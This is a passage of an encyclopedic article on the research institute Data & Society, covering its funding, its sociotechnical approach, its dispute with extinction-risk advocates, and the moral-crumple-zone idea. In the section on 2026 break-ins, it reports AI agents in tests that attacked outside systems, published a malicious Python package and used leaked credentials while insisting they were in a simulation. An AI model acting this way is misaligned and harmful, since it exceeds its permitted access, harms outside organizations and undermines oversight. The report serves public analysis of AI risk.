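# Data &amp; Society: its reports, Points blog and Databites talks on AI's social effects

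## What Data & Society is, what it publishes and who pays for it

Data & Society is a nonprofit research and policy institute in New York. Its staff study how data systems, automation and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people, workplaces and public institutions, largely through interviews, fieldwork and policy analysis. They examine a technology together with the people and organizations around it, an approach they call sociotechnical. The institute publishes reports and essays, holds public events and increasingly argues for particular laws. In its latest reported year it spent about $6.7 million, almost all of it from donations.

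The founder is danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case. She trained in computer science and then studied under anthropologists. She has worked at Microsoft Research since 2009 and is best known outside the field for a book on teenagers and social media.

### Founding and leadership

Accounts differ on whether Data & Society began in 2013 or 2014, and its own staff have used both years. Its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) gives 2013, the year of a founding gift from Microsoft. The program for its tenth-anniversary party, *Foreseeable Futures at 10* (2024), gives 2014. Both are defensible. In 2013 boyd set up the organization and found the money, and that December a notice on the website Boing Boing, *NYC think-tank devoted to critical analysis of Big Data seeks fellows* (2013), carried the call for the first class of fellows. The institute opened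 to the public on March 17, 2014, with a day-long workshop on the social, cultural and ethical side of "big data". Its co-hosts were New York University and the White House science office, according to the White House's *More Big (Data) Ideas* (2014). In *Degradation, Legitimacy Threats, and Isolation*, boyd (2024) recalls the workshop as the institute's first event.

Data & Society's first donors were Microsoft Research and Microsoft Corporation, the only names for 2013 in its *Funder List*, which lists donors by year without amounts. A year later, the Ford, MacArthur, Sloan, Knight, Gates and Open Society foundations had joined, along with the National Science Foundation. Some of this early money was for specific projects. According to Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society*, MacArthur gave $400,000 over two years for the Intelligence and Autonomy initiative, on software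 that makes decisions in place of people, and $875,000 for work on technology and education. MacArthur had also supported boyd's doctoral research.

Janet Haven, the current executive director, joined in February 2016 as the first director of programs, after more than a decade at the Open Society Foundations, the grantmaking network founded by George Soros (Data & Society, *Welcoming Janet Haven*, 2016). She became executive director in September 2017, while boyd stayed on as president, responsible for governance, outreach and new research opportunities (Data & Society, 2017). The handover finished in 2022 and 2023, when boyd gave up the board presidency and then her board seat. Charlton McIlwain, a New York University professor who writes on race and the internet, succeeded her as president, and boyd remains an adviser. By then the organization, which began with twelve fellows in a borrowed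 meeting room, had about forty staff (Data & Society, 2022).

Policy work grew under Haven. She sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US executive branch, from 2022 to 2025, according to Data & Society's *Janet Haven*. In 2024 the institute endorsed a bill in Congress, the AI Environmental Impacts Act, which it called "an unusual move for our independent research institute". Such moves have since become more common. During 2025 staff submitted a statement to the House Oversight Committee on the government's use of AI, sent comments on mental-health chatbots to the Food and Drug Administration, and argued in print against a federal ban on state AI laws.

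Data & Society's *Organizational Strategy* (2026) sets out the institute's plans from 2025 onward. For its first decade, the institute's stated aim was to produce evidence, and later to produce evidence that policymakers would use. It now plans to "build power toward social, economic, and environmental justice", in coalition with unions, community groups and activists, and to shift power away from the technology industry. The document also describes the institute's position as "neither anti-tech nor anti-innovation". These statements can both be true, but an organization that wants to reduce an industry's power has a stake in what its researchers find about that industry. The methods of its studies therefore need scrutiny, as those of a company's own studies do.

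### Reports, primers and policy briefs

The institute's main product is the research report, a long study that presents original fieldwork or gives an overview of a subject. Staff researchers usually write the reports, sometimes with outside co-authors. An early report, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (February 2015), used the history of autopilot and cruise control to examine who would be liable when driverless cars crash. In a recent one, *(404) Job Not Found* (February 2026), Anuli Akanegbu examines what employers mean by "AI literate" and how the label affects the careers of Black workers in Atlanta.

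Primers introduce a subject to officials, journalists or organizers in enough detail for them to act on it. The institute has published primers since its first event, for which it prepared a set. *Gear Shift* (2025), by the staff researcher Meg Young with Sarah Fox, Vinhcent Le and Oscar J. Romero Jr., explains how residents can influence what technology their city buys. Policy briefs are narrower and openly argumentative. In 2025 Brian J. Chen, the policy director, opened a series on "myths of AI" with a brief disputing claims that AI makes government and business more efficient. Tamara Kneese and Maia Woluchem followed with a brief disputing the idea that data centers will bring American prosperity.

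Researchers also write for academic journals. Between September 2023 and September 2024 they published 25 peer-reviewed articles and book chapters, compared with 11 of the institute's own reports, primers and briefs, according to Data & Society's *Contributions to the Field* (2024). The distinction matters to anyone citing the work, because outside referees have vetted the journal articles, while a brief is the institute's own statement of its case. The website lists everything together. Ten entries for February 2026 in Data & Society's *Library* include one report, one policy brief, two blog posts, an op-ed, an article in The Verge and four pieces of press coverage.

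### Points, the blog

Points carries short essays, often by people still working on a longer study. The institute ran it on Medium and now hosts it on its own site. The index of posts, Data & Society's *Points*, refers readers to Medium for more from before March 2024. The earliest entries there date from 2015 and 2016. Several came out of a week-long workshop on bots, the automated accounts then spreading on social media. In May 2016 boyd used the blog to argue that Facebook must answer to the public for its "Trending" box, and to introduce a new project on algorithms and public life.

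The blog's subjects have followed the institute's research. In January 2017 it carried many posts about propaganda, harassment and attempts to manipulate the news media. In 2025 and 2026 its headings included AI in science, digital health and people's relationship to technology. An August 2025 essay by Livia Garofalo, Joan Mukogosi and Maia Woluchem looked at what reopening the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to power the AI boom means for people who live nearby.

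Staff write much of Points, but outsiders contribute too. In November 2025 Emnet Tafesse, a researcher at the institute, and Abigail Oppong curated a series by writers from Africa, Asia, South America and the Caribbean on whether AI reinforces imbalances of power or reshapes them. According to Data & Society's summary, Priya Goswami described in one piece how India's door-to-door health workers have also become data collectors.

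The number of people who read it is hard to establish because the index lists titles and dates but no reader counts. Tech Policy Press collaborated on a 2025 series about technology companies and democracy, which put the institute's contributors before a second audience. A hostile profile of the institute, with sources last checked in 2022, cites a Points essay from January 2017 as part of its main evidence. These indirect signs suggest attention from people who already follow technology policy, but they are little evidence about a wider public.

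### Databites and other public events

Databites are the institute's talks, which began in its first year. No. 4, on July 31, 2014, was a lunchtime conversation about DNA, identity and surveillance between the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the artist Heather Dewey-Hagborg, according to Data & Society's *DNA, Identity, Surveillance, Ethics* (2014). Four years later, Databites had become evening-length events for outsiders. The Social Science Research Council's *Databite No. 112* (2018) lists an hour of talks and questions at the institute's Manhattan office, followed by a two-hour reception.

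Speakers are typically academics with new books, staff researchers with new reports, or practitioners who can respond to either. Ruha Benjamin spoke on *Race After Technology*, and Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein on *Data Feminism*. In Databite No. 135, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish spoke with Dina Sarro and William Ratliff about bringing an AI tool into hospital care. The running list, Data & Society's *Databites* (2017), numbers the talks up to 161, a discussion of attempts to make generative AI misbehave. The series has continued without numbers into 2026, with sessions on chatbots in mental health care and on the Akanegbu report. Most talks are available as video, podcast and transcript. The audio is on the institute's general podcast feed, alongside other productions such as one on gig workers in Bangladesh and Brazil.

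The largest public effort so far was "Understanding AI", four events that the institute held with the New York Public Library in 2025. Their titles give the range:

- "What the Public Needs to Know"
- "Standing Up for Human Value in the AI Economy"
- "The Environmental Costs of AI Are Surging – What Now?"
- "Reorienting AI for the Public Interest"

In Data & Society's *Annual Report* (2026), Haven wrote that the series drew thousands of participants, and staff reported sold-out audiences. That is good evidence of demand, but not of whether people learned anything.

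The institute is now trying to turn this kind of public education into a standing program, AI Civics, directed by Meg Young. The program began in 2026 with the Digital Public Library of America, which works with libraries across the country, and is too new to have results. It aims to build a national coalition that teaches people how to influence local decisions about AI, such as whether a school district or employer adopts it. Young argues that students, families and workers seldom get a say until the system is already running. AI Civics grew out of the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, a project in which researchers worked with the city of San José and a coalition of government agencies on ways to assess AI tools. Data & Society's *Our Impact* states that the lab "reached millions" but doesn't explain how they were counted.

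### Fellows, alumni and residents

Data & Society recruited fellows before it did almost anything else. In its 2013 call, it sought a mixed group of researchers, entrepreneurs, activists, journalists and "geeks", each with a project that could inform the public or shape society. Tim Hwang, a lawyer and technologist, was an early fellow. He led the Intelligence and Autonomy initiative and in 2015 wrote for The Atlantic, Slate and Quartz. He also published an essay with another fellow, Karen Levy, on the ethics of how designers make a machine appear to its users (Data & Society's *Tim Hwang* collects the pieces). Later classes of fellows ended their year with a round of Databites talks. At No. 133, for example, the historian Dan Bouk showed how to read US census data as a historical source.

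The fellowship program has since shrunk or changed. The institute's annual report for 2023 had a section on fellowships, and the one for 2025 has none. The accounts include $30,000 for fellows in the year to May 2024 and nothing the year after. The institute also has affiliates, a looser arrangement that has lasted longer. They take part in events and conversations and sometimes write reports, and eleven joined in May 2023.

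Several people have gone from the institute to prominent posts:

- Robyn Caplan, a senior researcher who studied how platforms moderate content, was to become an assistant professor of technology policy at Duke University in July 2023, as Data & Society (2023) announced, and to stay on as an affiliate.
- Alondra Nelson, the speaker at Databite No. 4, sat on the board from 2016 until she joined the Biden administration in 2021. She became acting head of the White House science office and led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles.
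- John Palfrey, a founding board member who left in 2017, is now president of the MacArthur Foundation, one of the institute's steadiest donors.

These careers are evidence that the institute has ties to people who make policy, but they don't show that its research changed a decision. To show that, one would have to find the research in the decision itself. Nelson was an established scholar before joining the board, and MacArthur was already giving in 2014, before Palfrey ran it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, joined the institute's board after he had co-written the Blueprint at the White House.

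In October 2026 Data & Society and the Roosevelt Institute (2026), a New York think tank on economic policy, named three new residents to study how public policy should shape investment in generative AI. Advait Arun works on capital markets at the Center for Public Enterprise, Danica Yu is a technology fellow at the Ford Foundation, and Matthew Scherer is a fellow at the Open Markets Institute. They are the fourth cohort of the Good Life Residency. Ford also donates to Data & Society, and Felicia Wong, who sits on its board, used to run the Roosevelt Institute.

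### Money and independence

The "Financials" page of the 2025 annual report has no figures, but the tax filings and audited accounts are public. The table shows figures in millions of dollars from the tax filings in ProPublica's *Data & Society Research Institute*.

| Year to May | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.37 | 0.21 |
| 2016 | 4.90 | 3.69 |
| 2018 | 7.18 | 5.15 |
| 2020 | 6.46 | 5.68 |
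| 2022 | 3.29 | 5.25 |
| 2024 | 5.86 | 5.94 |
| 2025 | 6.61 | 6.67 |

In the latest year, revenue was $6,606,356 and expenses were $6,671,515, a shortfall of about $65,000. The swings in revenue look worse than they are because Data & Society can record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. Pay and benefits made up 82 percent of spending.

The 2025 report thanks 23 donors. Most are large American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Hewlett, Packard, Mellon, Kellogg, Robert Wood Johnson and Open Society. Others, such as Omidyar Network (eBay) and Craig Newmark Philanthropies (Craigslist), distribute fortunes made in technology. Microsoft is not listed, and the closest to a corporate donor is a technology ethics lab that IBM runs with the University of Notre Dame. Government funding was only $70,707 in the year to May 2025. According to Data & Society's *Financial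 Statements* (2026), three donors, whom the accounts do not name, supplied about 64 percent of that year's revenue, up from 46 percent the year before.

Since January 2020 the institute has screened gifts under a written policy, which it summarized in a 2023 public statement. Staff consider a prospective donor's ethics, its other beneficiaries, its commitment to diversity and the conditions on the gift. They refuse money from anyone whose conduct clearly conflicts with the institute's values or whose support might appear to influence its work. The institute must know who its donors are, but they may remain anonymous to the public. The funder list for 2022 includes an "Anonymous" entry, and outsiders cannot check that donor.

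The older worry is corporate influence, mainly from Microsoft. The company made its last grant in 2017, but its connection through the founder lasted until 2022. Until then, boyd chaired the board while working at Microsoft Research, and tax filings show that the institute paid her nothing. Recent work shows little deference to Microsoft. The institute has attacked the data-center boom, in which Microsoft is a leading builder, and the Three Mile Island essay is about a plant whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. But all of this work came after the grants, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft influenced the institute from 2013 to 2017.

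InfluenceWatch's *Data & Society*, a profile on a website of the conservative Capital Research Center, calls the institute "left-of-center", accuses it of promoting censorship and points to the "left-leaning" foundations that fund it. The censorship charge rests partly on a January 2017 Points essay in which Alice Marwick argued that the technology industry's commitment to free speech fails people who face organized harassment. Her essay supports more moderation of online speech, and readers will differ on whether that amounts to promoting censorship. The institute's general leanings are hard to dispute, since its strategy includes the phrases "tech oligarchs" and "structural fights for equity".

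Data & Society says in *Our Supporters* that it takes no funding that would interfere with its work and that it protects its researchers' independence. It also publishes its donor list, tax filings and audits. In its gift policy, the institute asks donors to share its values, which guards better against an oil company or a social media platform than against donors who already think like the staff. When the foundations and the staff agree, it is therefore hard to tell who persuaded whom. Haven came from Open Society, but the foundation was already a donor two years before she arrived.

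The institute's accounts show how donors can affect its choice of subjects, though no public record shows whether a donor has ever changed a conclusion. In the year to May 2025, donors restricted the purpose or timing of 86 percent of the $6.5 million they contributed, compared with 73 percent of contributions a year earlier. Over the two years to May 2025, the institute's unrestricted reserves fell from $7.5 million to $3.6 million, leaving it less to spend on questions that no funder has chosen to support.

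## The sociotechnical approach and the dispute over extinction risk

Most of Data & Society's studies take a sociotechnical approach, which treats a machine and the people, institutions and power around it as one system. This approach also informs the institute's long argument with people who put extinction risk first, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. The institute's staff accept that the risk may exist, but dispute how much of lawmakers' attention it deserves and who gets to decide.

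### What "sociotechnical" means

The fullest definition of "sociotechnical" comes from *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a May 2024 brief by Chen and Jacob Metcalf, who was then running the institute's AI on the Ground research program. They complained that officials and companies had taken up the word without agreeing on what it meant. Some used it for the truism that technology affects society, which treats the two as separate. Chen and Metcalf hold that nobody can explain one without the other, and that the place to look for causes is "in the middle", where people and machines meet. A model can work perfectly in the laboratory and still fail because of how people use it, or because it disrupts the institution that bought it. Engineers still have to ask whether the code works, and sociotechnical researchers add questions about what happens after release.

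Chen and Metcalf call the sociotechnical approach "an empirical method" and say that it is not a placeholder for "good" or "woke". A sociotechnical study could find that an AI system does people a great deal of good.

The term "sociotechnical" comes from a study of coal mining. After the Second World War, a group of British sociologists founded the Tavistock Institute, and one of their first paying clients was a mine owner who wanted more coal. The owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns were eroding the gains. The researchers watched and interviewed the miners. Under the old method, small, stable teams had each worked their own tunnel and been paid by weight, so they saw their results at once and competed with other teams. The new machines needed many workers together, and productivity was now measured for all of them combined.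 The researchers concluded that the owner could restore efficiency only by treating the machinery and the miners' social life as a single unit.

For policymakers, Chen and Metcalf turn it into three questions:

- What are the systems around the technology?
- What problem can the technology actually solve?
- What power inequalities are at play?

On the second, they cite an app for tracking home health aides that made care worse. On the third, they describe how OpenAI kept toxic language out of a chatbot. The company needed labeled examples of such language and hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya. The firm's poorly paid workers had to read accounts of sexual abuse and violence so that users would see less of this material.

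The third question is less neutral than the others because it assumes that inequalities are present, and a researcher who looks for them will usually find them. This is somewhat at odds with the claim that the approach is a method and not a set of issues. However, a test of the chatbot's output would not have revealed the workers in Kenya.

The approach also implies that if harm arises from how a product and an institution interact, developers remain legally responsible after release. Lawmakers have only partly accepted this. During negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, two European Parliament committees proposed that AI standards take "sociotechnical aspects" into account. The proposal failed, and the final text concentrates on technical standards.

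### Sepsis Watch

The institute's best-known example is Sepsis Watch, a hospital warning system that uses AI to estimate how likely a patient in the emergency department is to develop sepsis. Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that is treatable but hard to diagnose early. A team at Duke University and its health system built the tool. *Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 Data & Society report by Elish and Watkins, describes what happened when the hospital began using it.

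Rapid response nurses received the warnings and passed them on to doctors. That small step disrupted the hospital's routines, because a nurse was now bringing a doctor a diagnostic judgment the nurse couldn't explain. Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious. The nurse practitioner Dina Sarro says in the press article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that when they asked why the software had picked out a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm".

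The nurses found ways around this. They used what they knew of the team's schedules, chose how to present a risk score to a particular doctor, and developed new routines for handling alerts. Elish and Watkins call this "repair" work, because the tool had broken social arrangements that somebody had to mend before the tool could function. The designers had modeled physicians' diagnostic skill but hadn't foreseen that nurses and technicians would do most of the work of operating the system and interpreting its output, so the hospital had to train and involve them too.

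This is good evidence that the tool needed labor its designers had overlooked. It is weaker evidence about the effect on patients. Chen and Metcalf write that the staff's practices "made the difference", but a study of one hospital can't separate the nurses' contribution from the model's. A stronger test would compare several hospitals that use the same software but organize their nurses differently.

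### Whether the warnings distract

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers and executives in signing a 22-word statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Jenna Burrell, then Data & Society's director of research, replied within days in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (Burrell, 2023). She argued that the statement seemed intended to drown out other problems, such as racial bias in facial recognition and the exploitation of the workers who help build AI. Burrell drew on a 2010 book by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who thought that technologists' fixation on a future "just around the corner" absolved them of responsibility for the present.

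The institute made a similar argument in Washington. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) told a Senate forum that a doomsday situation was "to be sure, a risk", but one of many, and that it shouldn't distract Congress from harms Americans already suffer. The 2024 brief likewise includes "the risk of catastrophic injury to humanity" among AI's possible effects.

In March 2024 Data & Society and 20 other organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Consumer Reports, wrote to the US commerce secretary about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the new US AI Safety Institute. In the letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024), the signatories granted that new risks deserve "some attention", but not at the expense of work on AI's existing effects on jobs, medical care and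 policing. NIST faced budget cuts at the time, and the trade-off is plausible in an underfunded agency because staff who study one danger have less time for another.

Distraction from AI's immediate harms is harder to find among the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much each would matter.

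The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the scale shown. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
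| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read about extinction worried more about it, and on most measures they worried no less about anything else. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after correction and didn't recur in the larger Study 3. Every group in Study 3 rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

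The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This overstates the result, because the participants read five items once and the researchers measured only concern, whereas Burrell and Haven were also worried about laws and budgets. The extinction-risk side does have money. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts one foundation's spending on alignment-focused safety research at $336 million. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Metcalf told Hendrix that nonprofits close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate where giving does the most good, spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. Neither figure shows that the same donors would otherwise have paid for work on biased hiring software.

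Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who promote AI safety and presumably hoped for a different result. Seismic also found that people rank existential risk lowest among their worries about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

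### Whether anyone can test the claim

Burrell's second objection was that a disaster that has not happened yet "cannot be disproven". Haven repeated it to the Senate, calling hypothetical AI threats unprovable and unfalsifiable by definition.

This is right about the bare claim, and putting a number on it helps less than one might expect. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Humanity's survival to 2036 wouldn't refute that estimate. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, Daniel Castro objects that such figures have no empirical basis, since there is no past record to calculate them from. Castro opposes slowing AI down, a position Haven's argument doesn't require, so people with quite different politics now use the same premise.

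But Castro also breaks the scenario into steps. An AI system would have to become far more capable, acquire aims that conflict with ours, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection and overcome any remaining obstacles. Researchers can test several of these steps now, and have demonstrated parts of the sequence in controlled settings, so people can gather evidence about the risk even if they can't for its final step. Haven gave a similar example in the same Senate statement, saying that researchers better understood how a model might threaten human existence because they could test whether generative AI would help create new poisons.

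Haven also drew a contrast with nuclear weapons, whose effects people had seen before governments acted. The 2024 paper *Big bang, low bar* answers critics who want to set aside talk of AI doomsday. Its title means that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be to merit attention. That is a good reason to study extinction risk, but it doesn't settle whether the subject should come before everything else.

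Burrell also cited the forecasters' record. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, yet in 2023 there was a shortage of them. Elon Musk had promised that self-driving cars would soon replace human drivers. Three years later, driverless cars carry passengers, but only within carefully defined operating conditions, according to the Center for Data Innovation, so Musk's timetable still looks wrong. Both forecasts were about adoption, in hospitals and on roads, where someone taking the sociotechnical approach would expect delay. They are weaker evidence about what AI models will be able to do.

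The critics have made forecasts too. In 2024 Metcalf told Hendrix that the future of AI was "much more mundane" than others predicted, and Burrell hoped for tools limited to specific tasks such as diagnosing disease. By 2026 general-purpose models were working alone on hacking exercises for up to 34 hours.

### Who gains from the fear

Burrell noticed that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the extinction statement soon after suggesting that European regulation might drive the company out of Europe. The rules covered present issues such as copyright, privacy and police use of AI. A distant catastrophe was easier for the industry to discuss than these issues, and it made the product sound powerful. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes a similar case by comparing AI companies to tobacco companies. Tobacco companies responded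 to inconvenient science by sowing doubt, while in Kayser-Bril's account AI companies respond by raising many possible future dangers.

A motive for making a claim is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. The motive is also less clear than in 2023, because Altman, Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all since expressed support for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. That would hurt their companies to some extent, although a coordinated slowdown might also protect the firms already ahead.

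The institute's researchers have pursued the argument about power furthest in "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power", a special issue of the journal First Monday published in April 2024. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can publish about the industry. They had gathered papers that authors were struggling to publish elsewhere. Earlier reviewers had called some of these papers too negative or too sweeping. The editors took this as a symptom of the problem, but the reviewers could equally have been right that the papers were too sweeping. The contributors then reviewed one another's work, which is a weaker check than review by strangers.

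In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues trace how people concerned with extinction risk built a community through web forums, career advice and forecasting. Some in that community concede part of the criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that, by working outside universities, these researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

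In another paper Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres trace the race to build human-level AI to a bundle of utopian ideologies. Torres told Hendrix that profit is at most half the explanation for the leading AI companies, because several founders believed in superintelligence before they had anything to sell. This conflicts with Burrell's essay, because if the founders are sincere, their warnings aren't simply a cover for business. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren’t binary*, defenders of AI safety research reply that the "bundle" conflates distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. The defenders are right that an idea's origins can't refute it, though origins do help explain which ideas found rich backers.

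### "Safety" as a banner

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, makes a subtler objection, aimed at a compromise. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety broadly enough to cover both threats to humanity and harms to individuals, which pleased many advocates. Chen thought they were giving something up, because once everyone agrees that the goal is "safe AI", the remedies shrink to standards, audits and reporting requirements, and nobody asks whether an employer should be watching its workers so closely at all.

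Chen models the argument on Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. President Truman's administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from lawless violence. Murakawa argues that this promise made lawful violence more legitimate, and that reform came to mean modernizing police bureaucracy. The analogy suggests how a word can narrow a debate, but it isn't evidence that the same thing happened with AI.

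Later events only partly support Chen. The institute relies on the remedies that Chen found too narrow. Three weeks after the essay, Haven asked Congress to mandate "rigorous testing, evaluation, and reporting regimes", and the joint letter asked NIST for better measurement. Chen's position and the institute's are compatible if audits are treated as a minimum. Haven also wanted the law to protect the option of not using AI at all. Some who fear extinction have moved well beyond audits. By 2026, members of Congress had proposed a ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development.

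Groups can also cooperate around a shared word while disagreeing about its meaning. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a "boundary object" in this sense. In 2026 Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders endorsed the same declaration of AI priorities. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, these included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable.

### What the 2026 break-ins change

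In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, lists cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The essay, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, urges both fear and aggressive regulation.

The most detailed account is an assessment that Anthropic published in September. Four of its models had been given hacking exercises and told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it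 was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model's behavior barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic judged the behavior reckless, but found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide.

These incidents make one part of Haven's 2023 statement outdated, because it treated an AI that "finds and attacks vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure" as a thought experiment. A software repository isn't a power grid, but the models did find and attack vulnerabilities, and outsiders bore the consequences. An institute that wants policy to start from documented harms therefore has reason to count loss of control among them. The incidents provide much weaker support for concerns about extinction. None of the models in Anthropic's cases had a goal of its own that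 conflicted with human survival, and one stopped its attack when it recognized that the target was real.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures other issues. The circumstances of these tests support this objection. An outside contractor had built the exercises, someone had misconfigured them, the instructions set no limits on which systems the models could attack, and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But the model also mattered. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Because all three models faced the same circumstances, a full explanation also needs the technical half of the sociotechnical approach.

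The break-ins also test the claim, made in both Haven's statement and the joint letter, that methods for today's harms will work for new ones. Monitoring, disclosure and outside review did carry over, and Anthropic has given the evaluator METR wide access to investigate. But existing pre-release tests were not enough. Anthropic had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, and its audits gave no warning. Someone has to design and fund such tests with this danger in mind.

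Data & Society set out its priorities for the year before any of this became public. In the April 2026 annual report, the executive director tied the organization's work on AI governance to "job precarity, cost of living, and the changing climate", and called for governance "grounded in lived reality, not hype".

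## Blamed operators, manipulated media and monitored workers

The nurses who worked with Sepsis Watch had to answer to doctors for a judgment that software had made. Data & Society's researchers have found people in similar positions in cockpits, newsrooms and Uber cars. Their best-known idea from this work is the moral crumple zone, which describes a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when the whole system fails.

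### Who was liable when autopilots failed

The idea came out of the Intelligence and Autonomy initiative, which Hwang led at first and Elish led later. Elish is an anthropologist who had done fieldwork among people involved in US Air Force drone operations. The initiative studied AI systems where people use them, rather than what Data & Society called "utopian dreaming or dystopian fears". Besides MacArthur, its early funders included Microsoft Research.

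Around 2015 many commentators expected driverless cars to cause a legal crisis, because a crash might have no human driver to hold responsible. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, checked this expectation against the history of autopilots. Reporters had long described autopilots as replacements for pilots. In 1947 a military plane flew itself from Newfoundland to England on instructions from punched cards, while most of the crew played cards and read. Liability mostly stayed where it was, rather than moving to the manufacturers as autopilots took over more of the flying.

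In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet, and the court held that the pilot had caused the crash partly by not using the autopilot. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiff argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot by accident because the switch had no guard. The claim against the manufacturer failed because its manual had warned of the danger. Plaintiffs sometimes won when they could prove a malfunction, but a crash usually destroys the evidence. A federal regulation underlies these rulings by making the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over it.

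Elish and Hwang concluded that a legal crisis was unlikely, since courts would fit driverless cars into existing law as they had autopilots. They thought the existing law was the problem, because it made the operator a "liability sponge" who absorbed responsibility that belonged partly to designers and engineers. Their cases show manufacturers escaping liability more clearly than they show pilots bearing it, because the airline usually pays for its pilots' mistakes. In a 1968 case, an autopilot malfunction injured a passenger, and an appeals court required the airline to prove that it couldn't have known of or prevented the cause.

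### Air France 447

Elish (2019) broadened the argument from lawsuits to blame in general in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a journal article that grew out of a 2016 conference paper. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. Elish's main example is the Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

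An Airbus normally flies under Normal Law, in which the computer overrides any pilot command that would take the plane outside safe limits, for example by causing a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. When the computer lacks a reading it needs, the plane switches to Alternate Law, and the pilots fly without that protection.

Less than two hours into the flight, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed, so it disconnected and the plane went into Alternate Law. One of the two junior pilots pulled back on the stick, which raised the nose, and a recorded voice announced a stall. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the pilot kept trying to climb. The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees, and the plane would stall at about 10. The angle reached 23 degrees and later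 41, so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to set off the alarm.

The controls made matters worse because they gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. At one point, one pushed his stick forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

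French investigators named a combination of causes, including the feedback the pilots received, their training and their responses. American news coverage focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

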